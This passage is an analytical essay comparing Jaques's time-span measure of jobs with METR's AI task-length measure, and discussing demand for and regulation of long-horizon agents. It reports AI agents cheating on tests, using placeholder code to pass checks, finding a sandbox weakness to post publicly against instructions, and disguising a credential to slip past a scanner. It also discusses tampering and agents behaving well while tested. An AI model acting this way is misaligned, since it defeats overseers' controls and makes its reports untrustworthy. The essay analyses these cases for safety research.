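Other studies tested parts of the theory. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees and found that the amount of work, as Jaques defined it, predicted actual pay, and that employees' views of fair pay stayed stable over three months. A 1972 study of 167 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, was less favourable. Jaques had claimed that people doing work of the same level would agree on fair pay to within 5 per cent, but the operators' answers had a standard deviation of 12.8 per cent of the average. The study assumed that all the operators had the same time span, without measuring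 it.

### Problems with the measure

Laner and colleagues tried time-span measurement for about 18 months in several industrial plants near San Francisco. They found that equally competent analysts could get different time spans for the same job, especially for wage earners' jobs. For the simplest jobs, they knew no analyst who would defend even his own results with complete confidence. Analysts agreed much more closely on managers' jobs. Laner and colleagues also criticised the method for relying on the single longest assignment, because omitting one assignment can change the result completely.

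The later version of the method can rely entirely on an interview with the employee's manager. Many managers think of their subordinates' work as a continuous flow, so the analyst must teach them to describe it as separate assignments with deadlines. Laner and colleagues call this "semantic re-education", and it may encourage managers to give answers that fit the theory. The researchers found that talking to the employee and watching the work always added something important.

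Glacier's wage earners refused to let the company base their pay on time span, even as a trial. Laner and colleagues thought these workers wanted pay to reflect other demands too, such as physical effort and experience. The researchers still considered the method valuable for managerial jobs, where they thought it had no serious competitor.

A further problem is that time span, rank and pay rise together. In three studies of the Canadian armed forces that Craddock lists, the correlation between time span and rank was 0.96 in the air force, 0.84 in the army and 0.74 in the navy. In other studies, students and pay administrators judged fair pay for different levels of a hierarchy, and their judgements correlated with level at between 0.88 and 0.94. Rank therefore predicts judgements of fair pay about as well as time span does. People may simply think it fair for senior staff to earn more, as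 they usually do.

Independent evidence is also limited. Jaques's direct collaborators supplied some of the main results, and several of the studies are unpublished theses. According to a profile in strategy+business, Jaques insisted that he alone had a testable theory of management. Tests of the theory mostly concern pay and rank, and neither measures how much of the world a person has to take into account.

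### Why long spans and wide scope may go together

A longer time span could widen a job's scope in the way step 5 suggests. A plant manager judged on this month's output needs working machines and enough staff. If he is also given five years to extend the plant, he has reason to deal with builders, lenders and the planning authority.

But wide scope may instead require long projects. A large port can take many years to build, so the size of the project determines the company's horizon. Jaques and Bygrave (2001) similarly propose longer planning horizons for the top level of larger organisations, up to 25 years. This recommendation is not evidence that a longer plan would widen a small firm's concerns.

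Higher rank may also explain both longer time horizons and wider influence. People who are promoted usually get a larger budget, more staff and longer assignments at the same time, so comparing existing jobs can't isolate the effect of the horizon. A company could test it by giving some plant managers five-year targets and others one-year targets, without changing their rank, budget or staff. If the managers with five-year targets began to influence more of the outside world, the horizon would be the likely cause.

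Measuring the size of a job separately from its time span would also help. Laner and colleagues describe a proposal to add up all the resources an employee can commit before the manager checks, including staff time, equipment and buildings. Suppose a manager checks two buyers every week, and one can spend £500 between checks and the other £5 million. Their jobs have the same time span, but the second is 10,000 times as large by this measure. In 1969 the proposal was not yet ready for practical use.

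### Jobs that break the pattern

Jaques did not treat time span as a measure of scope. Christian (2004), in *Time Span of Discretion Matters, and not Complexity*, quotes a colleague's recollection that Jaques "absolutely rejected" judging the size of a job by the problems its holder had to handle. The army report likewise gives many specialist scientists and engineers a time span of five to eight years, which can be as long as that of a general with thousands of soldiers. It recommends judging the level of the specialists' work regardless of how many people they manage.

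A forester who plants spruce for felling in fifty years has a long horizon but a narrow job. He chooses the species and spacing, keeps out deer and decides when to thin the trees. The price of timber in fifty years is part of his goal's causal footprint, but he cannot foresee it or do much about it. His time span as Jaques measured it may be much shorter than fifty years, for example if the longest task his manager gives him is to have nine-tenths of the seedlings alive after five years.

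A researcher who follows the same 2,000 people from birth to age forty also has a long horizon. The study's footprint is wide because it depends on funding, privacy law and whether people move away. But most of the researcher's work is staying in touch with the participants and asking them comparable questions each time. Trying to improve their lives during the study could spoil the results, so the researcher's long-horizon goal is a reason to leave much of the world alone.

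A currency trader who closes every position by the evening has a horizon of a day, yet news from almost any country can affect the result. Jaques's original definition might still give the trader a long time span, because luck can hide poor judgement. Suppose slightly poor judgement costs £1,000 a day on average, while daily results vary randomly with a standard deviation of £20,000. After *n* days, the expected loss is £1,000 × *n* and the typical effect of luck is £20,000 × √*n*. These are equal after 400 trading days, or more than a year and a half, so the trader's poor judgement can go undetected for longer than that of many managers.

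An ambulance dispatcher is a clearer exception. She has seconds to decide which crew to send, and her decision depends on traffic, other emergencies and which hospitals have room. If she is slightly slow, a comparison of response times will show it within weeks, which puts her at Jaques's lowest level. Yet her job covers a whole city, because she can reach every crew by radio or telephone.

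## What longer AI task lengths show about reach

Length and scope can vary independently for AI agents, as they do for ambulance dispatchers and foresters. METR's "time horizons" measure task length, which is how hard a task an agent can finish. Their rapid rise therefore does not by itself show that agents now pursue goals with later deadlines and wider causal footprints.

### How METR measures task length

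*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times each, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

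METR then fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person a time *t*. METR chooses *h* and β to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

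Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The agent then succeeds on 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate is at least 80 per cent only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours. An agent with a "12-hour" horizon may therefore be fairly reliable only for work that takes a person up to about an hour.

### Readings at the edge of the test

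METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few long tasks largely determine the result for a strong model.

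Results on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's performance would have been better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports the measurement as "at least 16 hours" and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

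In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. This result is even harder to interpret than the previous one because the task-length estimate depends on how METR counts cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
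|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

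### What the measure leaves out

Even if we knew an agent's task length precisely, we would know little about its evaluation horizon. METR designs its tasks so that a program can score the result as soon as the agent finishes, without waiting for later consequences. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a person finishes a 12-hour task in three hours, so its evaluation horizon is three hours. If a new model can do 24-hour tasks at eight times human speed, the task length has doubled but the evaluation horizon is still three hours.

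The tasks also have small footprints by design. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, so that people and AI agents who know nothing about the project can attempt them on equal terms. Lee contrasts them with real workplace tasks, which often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Under these conditions, a goal depends on more of the world.

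Agents do less well under such conditions. METR reports that they did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance dropped substantially in later work when it judged their results as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Their abilities also vary by subject. The original tasks all involved software or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR now expects task lengths across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent has a 12-hour task length in software, a task length a hundred times shorter in another area would be about seven minutes. Growth in the software figure is therefore weak evidence that agents can steer suppliers, customers or councils.

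The standard scoring can even lower the measured task length of an agent that reaches beyond its task. When GPT-5.6 Sol got an answer by exploiting the test environment, METR counted the attempt as a failure. This makes sense for measuring ability at the intended work, but a model with a lower measured task length may be more willing to interfere with systems outside its task than one with a higher length.

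### A long job with a narrow goal

A very large job can have a narrow goal. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with about 64 copies running at once at the peak.

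The project's existing test suite had about a million checks and was written in a third language, so the same tests could be used on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code once every test passed on every type of computer and he had checked that the tests were really running. Bun reported that the work cost about $165,000 and that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

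Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. This doesn't mean that the agents had a task length of three years, because METR doesn't add up the time for work that people could easily divide. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the Bun project was translating 1,448 files, which many agents could do in parallel.

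The test results depended on the old code, the new code, the tests and the computers that ran them, so the agents had no reason to contact a customer or influence a rival. They did cause trouble within this small area. Some disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes to the shared files, and heavy tests crashed the machine several times. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, or translate into a working program, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

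The finished program affected much more than the agents' goal covered. From 17 June, Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code, its programming agent, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. One added a stray letter to the names of software packages on users' screens. If the goal had been that no user would ever meet a new fault, its footprint would have included how millions of people use Bun, and no fixed set of tests could have shown within 11 days whether the goal had been met.

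Suppose the bakery's owner instead leaves an agent in charge of the shop for a month and asks it to raise takings. Most of the work is tasks a person could do in a few minutes each, such as ordering flour, answering a complaint or changing a price. But the result depends on the wholesaler, the café next door and what customers tell one another, and the agent has no test for whether it has done enough. Apart from any planning that connects the small tasks, the work requires a much shorter task length than the Bun project did, but the agent's goal has a far wider footprint.

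### A result that escaped to the public internet

One of OpenAI's agents exceeded its limits even though its goal was narrow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Whether such a proof is correct depends only on the mathematics, not on how long the model works on it.

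OpenAI also tested the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public website, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, which was meant to keep it off outside systems, blocked it from doing so. The model searched for about an hour until it found a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the result.

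OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen its method. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the submission, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

The contest had a precise, automatic score, and posting the result could not improve that score. But the instructions required a public submission, so finishing the job depended on an outside website. A fixed test of success therefore narrows a footprint only if the rest of the instructions don't add outside steps. This failure also differs from the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which they made to get a passing score.

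The case also somewhat supports the view that longer task lengths matter. Earlier models met the same barrier and gave up, whereas this one persisted for an hour. Greater ability at long tasks let the agent act on a part of the job's footprint that earlier models could not reach, though it did not widen the footprint itself. That is an increase in the planner's ability to use distant influences, which is step 4 of the six-step argument.

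A long run also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in any hour, the chance of at least one breach is 1 per cent over ten hours and 18 per cent over two hundred. The real risk may grow faster, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The risk depends on how many hours the agent works, which METR's measure doesn't record.

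In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed. A control that checks one action at a time can miss a sequence like this. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks after restoring limited access.

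### How long deployed agents run

Most deployed agents have worked alone for much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. The threshold then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined.

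METR had estimated a task length of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models available at the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. Still, Anthropic concludes that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 per cent had some human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a run would take eight irreversible ones. The rate probably varies widely between agents, since one that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action with every reply, while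 one that edits files on a single computer may take none.

An agent can work without supervision and affect very little, or follow a person's instructions closely and do something dangerous. On Anthropic's scales from 1 to 10, automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

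People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. If longer task lengths lead users to delegate more complex work, more actions may go ahead without a person watching. However, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users, so approving fewer steps did not mean they had stopped paying attention.

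These figures have several weaknesses. They cover one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Claude classified the actions, and in Anthropic's checks it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not link its customers' separate actions into complete runs, so the data cannot show when harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful, as in OpenAI's second case. The data end in early 2026, before OpenAI reported on its long-running model.

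### Better guides to reach than length

An agent's outside contacts, permissions and test of success are better guides to how widely it will act than the length of its task is. The table compares four invented jobs at the bakery.

| Job for an AI agent | Time a person would need | Outside contacts | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the till's software | One year | None | Existing tests pass |
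| Text every customer about a price rise | Ten minutes | 3,000 customers | Messages sent |
| Order next week's flour | Twenty minutes | One wholesaler | Delivery matches the order |
| Run the shop and raise takings | One month | Customers, suppliers, the council | Open-ended |

Outside contacts limit which parts of the world the agent can change directly. The text message takes ten minutes and reaches 3,000 people, while the year-long software job reaches nobody until the owner installs the result. Permissions determine how much the agent can change through each contact. An agent that can spend £200 with the wholesaler can order too much flour, but one that can sign contracts can commit the bakery for years.

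The test of success affects which contacts the agent has reason to use. With a fixed test, the agent can stop once it passes. If the goal is to raise takings with no fixed target, another customer always helps, so the agent has a reason to keep looking for new ways to exert influence. As OpenAI's contest entry and the Hugging Face attack show, a fixed test gives less protection when the agent cannot pass it or when the instructions require an outside step.

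Training also affects whether an agent uses the access it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This suggests that a more capable model need not be more intrusive, but OpenAI was testing its own models in one kind of situation, and it designed the test after a known failure.

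The evidence for these guides comes from a few incidents and one company's usage data, which isn't enough to tell how much each one matters. A developer could test them by giving the same model jobs of different lengths with the same permissions, then jobs of the same length with different permissions, and counting the outside systems it tries to change. One advantage of contacts and permissions is that a designer can control them directly. The bakery's owner can take internet access away from the agent that rewrites the till's software without making its job harder, but not from the agent that runs the shop, because most of that agent's job is dealing with customers and suppliers.

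## The demand for AI agents with long-horizon objectives

A shop owner who wants higher profits next year may choose an agent that runs the shop, even though it needs wider access. If AI systems with long-horizon goals are much more useful than short-horizon ones, competition will push firms to adopt them, and few will limit themselves to short-horizon systems for safety's sake. Barak and Edelman, however, argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that short-horizon systems will provide most of AI's power.

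### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the product on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the company has tried it. The distinction also depends on complexity and the number of people involved, so it is broader than the evaluation horizon.

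They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, a reason the human can check. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can explain so simply, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of thousands of possible later moves. The firm would have to trust the strategy for years before seeing any benefit.

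Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be worth much. Because chaos limits prediction, they expect better information processing to help less as the horizon grows. Suppose a simple rule predicts the bakery's sales tomorrow to within 15 per cent and an advanced model predicts them to within 5 per cent. If both are wrong by 60 per cent when predicting sales ten years ahead, the advanced model has no advantage at that horizon. By this reasoning, an AI engineer would outperform a human engineer by more than an AI chief executive would outperform a human one.

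They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that people would lose control only if such systems were also far more useful than short-term AI in several key fields. Otherwise, people could use short-term AI to compete with a hostile system, for instance by finding and repairing security flaws before it could exploit them. People might also be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system.

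### Chief executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman support their claim with Swedish men's scores on tests for military service, which they take from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
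| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. Doctors and lawyers, whose decisions they say have a shorter horizon, score higher than most leaders but earn less.

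Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer found a similar pattern among 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 chief executives, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018). The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. Psychologists also interviewed the men to assess their non-cognitive ability, including traits such as persistence and emotional stability, and this predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did.

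However, chief executives can have moderate scores even if extra cognitive ability is useful in the job. Suppose company boards choose the best one in a thousand candidates on the sum of ten independent and equally important traits, including cognitive ability. The people they choose will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even if every extra point helps. The chief executives of the largest companies in the table are about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability.

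Adams and colleagues also found that pay and company size rose nearly in a straight line with the traits, with no clear point at which more ability stopped helping. But the relationship was weak, and cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-company chief executives. Science Norway reports another possible explanation from Knüpfer and his colleagues, that many of the cleverest people may not want the job.

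The essay's assumption about how these occupations differ in horizon is also doubtful. A commenter on the essay points out that mathematicians pursue programmes lasting many years, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence that ability matters less over long horizons, and even weaker evidence about AI systems whose abilities lie outside the human range.

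### What has changed in reinforcement learning

Barak and Edelman wrote that, as of 2022, reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. They expected long horizons to remain difficult because a system rewarded only at the end of a task may hardly ever receive that reward.

Suppose each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task will succeed, but only about four in 100,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. A system training on the longer task then has almost no successes to learn from. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1 per cent, the success rate on the longer task rises to 37 per cent.

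The essay's description of the limits of reinforcement learning is out of date. Since 2024, developers including OpenAI and DeepSeek have used the method to train language models to reason through long problems, rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code that passes its tests. These models have already learned from large amounts of text, so they can avoid many dead ends before reinforcement learning begins.

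These successes still fit its broader prediction that AI would advance fastest where people can grade the work quickly. A coding agent may work for hours, but a program can test the result in minutes and restart the task from the same point as often as needed. A company can't restart a ten-year strategy this way.

### Why owners may lengthen the horizon

Even an owner who wants only short-term work may end up judging it on later results. *Mechanism 1*, an online reply to the essay, describes a business that uses AI to write software. The business can read the code and ask the AI to explain it, or run it and see what happens in the first hour. Running the code often gives better information, but judging the AI on the results also rewards it for hiding faults, altering logs or faking user reports.

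If the business discovers the tampering months later, it can train the AI on those cases as examples of what to avoid. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that the business will never discover. In the second case, the AI cares about what people find out months later, although the business wanted only an hour's work. The reply's "wild" guess is a 40 per cent chance that tampering becomes a significant problem under methods like those of 2022.

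The same thing can happen without further training. Suppose 95 of a company's 100 AI systems have short-term goals and tamper when it helps today's score, while the other five have long-term goals and behave well so that the company keeps using them. If the company detects and removes 90 per cent of the tamperers, about ten short-term systems will remain, and the long-term systems will make up about a third of the total.

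One objection is that employers would have reason to deal with the cause of the tampering because they would suffer from it themselves. This seems likely if the damage soon affects their profits. But if a quick fix removes the visible problem, each firm may prefer it to a slower search for a real solution. Another participant in the discussion compares this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each use solves an immediate problem but adds to a later one.

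Delayed corrections to a reward also lengthen the evaluation horizon of a short task. A developer can reward an hour's work immediately, then revise the reward after learning how customers later behaved. The horizon then lasts until the final revision.

Competition can lengthen agents' horizons further. Suppose firms agree that a one-month horizon is safe, and each new generation of agents has a horizon 10 per cent longer than the last. After 26 generations, the horizon is about a year, although no firm made a large change. In the online discussion *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, one participant suggests that long-horizon systems might be only slightly better than short-horizon ones, with an advantage equivalent to 50 per cent more computing power, and that almost everyone might still choose them.

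Barak replies that the cost of training may rise so steeply with the horizon that the most economical horizon stays fairly short for a long time. This could slow the competition, depending on how quickly costs and benefits change with the horizon. Progress in reinforcement learning since 2022 makes it less safe to assume that long-horizon training will stay expensive.

Training on short tasks also doesn't prevent a system from learning about long periods. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, but the text describes wars, careers and the growth of companies, so they gain a reasonable understanding of long-term events. Such a model could help the bakery's owner think about the next ten years without having a ten-year goal itself. The same knowledge would make it better at pursuing a ten-year goal if someone gave it one.

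Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, disputes the essay's argument from chaos. She argues that wealth and technology can keep growing for long periods, so a planner can gain an advantage by accumulating them even if it can't predict the details. Barak answers that simple methods can forecast such trends about as well as complicated ones. But a planner can also gain by finding better ways to make resources grow, which his answer doesn't address.

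### Cutting a long project into short pieces

If short-term systems can do long projects in pieces, firms have less reason to buy long-term ones. In the discussion of *Mechanism 1*, Barak describes a company whose leaders want high profits in ten years. They ask for a new website feature that will improve a specific measure, such as page load time. Separate AI systems propose the feature, write the code, test it and evaluate the results, each with its own objective. The leaders can check whether the page loads faster without understanding the code.

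The managers keep the long-term aim, so they also have to choose short-term targets that together achieve it. Suppose the bakery's owner gives three AI systems weekly targets for flour costs, staff hours and speed of service. One buys cheaper flour, another cuts the Saturday shift, and the third removes the slowest items from the menu. All three meet their targets, but the bakery may lose its regular customers over the next year. The owner needs to check the combined effects of only three pairs of tasks here, but with 50 tasks there would be 1,225 pairs.

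If the owner asks another AI to choose the pieces and judges it on profit after ten years, she has brought back the long-term goal. If she chooses them herself, she may overlook opportunities. She will also find it hard to include steps that make sense only as part of a plan she cannot follow, although Barak and Edelman think leaving these out would lose little.

A participant who supports splitting up the work still questions how well people could supervise it. He compares the supervisors to people without software expertise overseeing the engineers who build Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good today. The engineers can criticise each other's work, but the supervisors may not know whom to believe. People usually trust experts whose advice has worked well over many years, but judging AI systems on that kind of record would lengthen the systems' horizon again.

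Some measures are also hard to define. Kosoy asks how people would specify what counts as preventing an attack, particularly if their model of the hardware leaves out a flaw that the attacker might exploit. Barak replies that security researchers already classify and score vulnerabilities and can check whether an attack works. Checking that one attack works is easier than checking that none will, so defenders may find it harder than attackers do to divide their work into pieces that people can check.

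Carlsmith considers the same approach for AI safety research. He thinks AI could do much of this work in short tasks, such as running an experiment, finding faults in code, attacking a system to test its security, or writing a paper under supervision. People would decide how the results affect the long-term future. He expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short anyway.

His main example is a person who wants to earn a billion dollars within about a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI of the kind MONA is meant to produce suggests one step at a time, aiming only to maximise the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the money, so it applies superhuman planning to a distant result that isn't its own goal.

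This depends on a good plan being easier to recognise than to invent. If the person judges plans poorly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to help an AI take power. That failure is less dangerous, though a mistaken safety plan could still do serious harm. He also acknowledges that some safety work may be too hard for people to check, that developers may fail to produce a system with only short-term goals, and that someone could easily turn such a system into a long-term planner. Even if the method works, it may not compete with training long-term systems directly.

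Researchers could measure what firms lose by splitting up the work. They could attempt a task whose results take a year to judge, using only systems trained on rewards that arrive within a day. If these systems did nearly as well as one trained on the final result, firms would have less reason to train systems over longer horizons.

### What buyers are asking for

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI on goals such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. He also points out that even systems for short tasks need some concern for the distant future. A developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. But the chatbot can follow a rule against helping people make bombs without planning ten years ahead, so this kind of concern need not give it a long-horizon objective.

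In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an intern-level AI assistant for its own research by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second goal suggests demand for more independent agents, but OpenAI could still judge an automated researcher one experiment or paper at a time.

Evidence on how people use agents suggests that they want finished pieces of work. Sumner accepted the rewritten Bun program once it passed its tests, and Claude Code usually worked for less than a minute before it stopped or a person stepped in. But buyers can only choose from the agents that exist, and they may ask for shorter tasks because they don't yet trust agents with longer ones. If firms keep spending on agents without seeing higher profits, some may start to judge the agents on profit instead.

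### Regulating long-term planning agents

If buyers do want long-horizon agents, developers' voluntary restraint may not last. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes regulating "long-term planning agents" as a class. It argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, whether or not developers train them with reinforcement learning.

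They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. If an agent recognises that it is being tested, it has reason to behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape control, and giving it one would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting so that regulators can find out about such agents in time.

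The proposal would address competition more directly than one company's promise, because it would also apply to that company's rivals. But regulators would have to decide how long "long-term" is and how much capability is too much. An agent with a rolling thirty-day horizon might fall outside the rule and still accumulate resources for years. A system trained only on short tasks might develop a long-term goal that its developer never intended. If the rule applied only to a system's original developer, others could get around it by turning a short-term system into a long-term planner.

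The loss from a ban on long-term AI depends partly on whether Barak and Edelman are right that people with short-term AI can do nearly as well as long-term AI. If they are right, the loss would be small, and firms would have less reason to evade the ban. If long-term AI is much more useful, the ban would matter more for safety but would be harder to enforce, particularly if some countries did not adopt it.

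Lawmakers have often decided which AI systems to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, also relied on a computing threshold. Computation is easier to measure than a system's goals, but a threshold based on it can treat a large model that answers single questions the same as one that runs a business.

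*Position* (2025) argues that computing power is a poor guide to the risk and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. This would distinguish an agent that works alone for days from one that asks for approval at every step, but it would not measure the evaluation horizon. The agents that rewrote Bun took many actions to produce a result that tests could check immediately, whereas an agent could approve a ten-year lease with a single action.

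Tech Policy Press' *AI agents why we should strategize on governance* recommends monitoring agents and describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and others to give them IDs. If an agent damaged another company's systems, an ID could help investigators identify the agent and whoever was responsible for it. IDs would be much easier to introduce than a ban, and would be useful for short-horizon agents too. But they would offer little protection against the agents that concern Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, which might do irreversible harm before anyone could respond.

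Regulators could also require developers to report how long after a system acts the results can still change its training reward, including through later revisions. If a developer rewards an agent within an hour and re-scores it a year later on the customer's profits, the reported horizon would be a year. The rule would still not cover a customer who gives a short-horizon system a ten-year goal after buying it.
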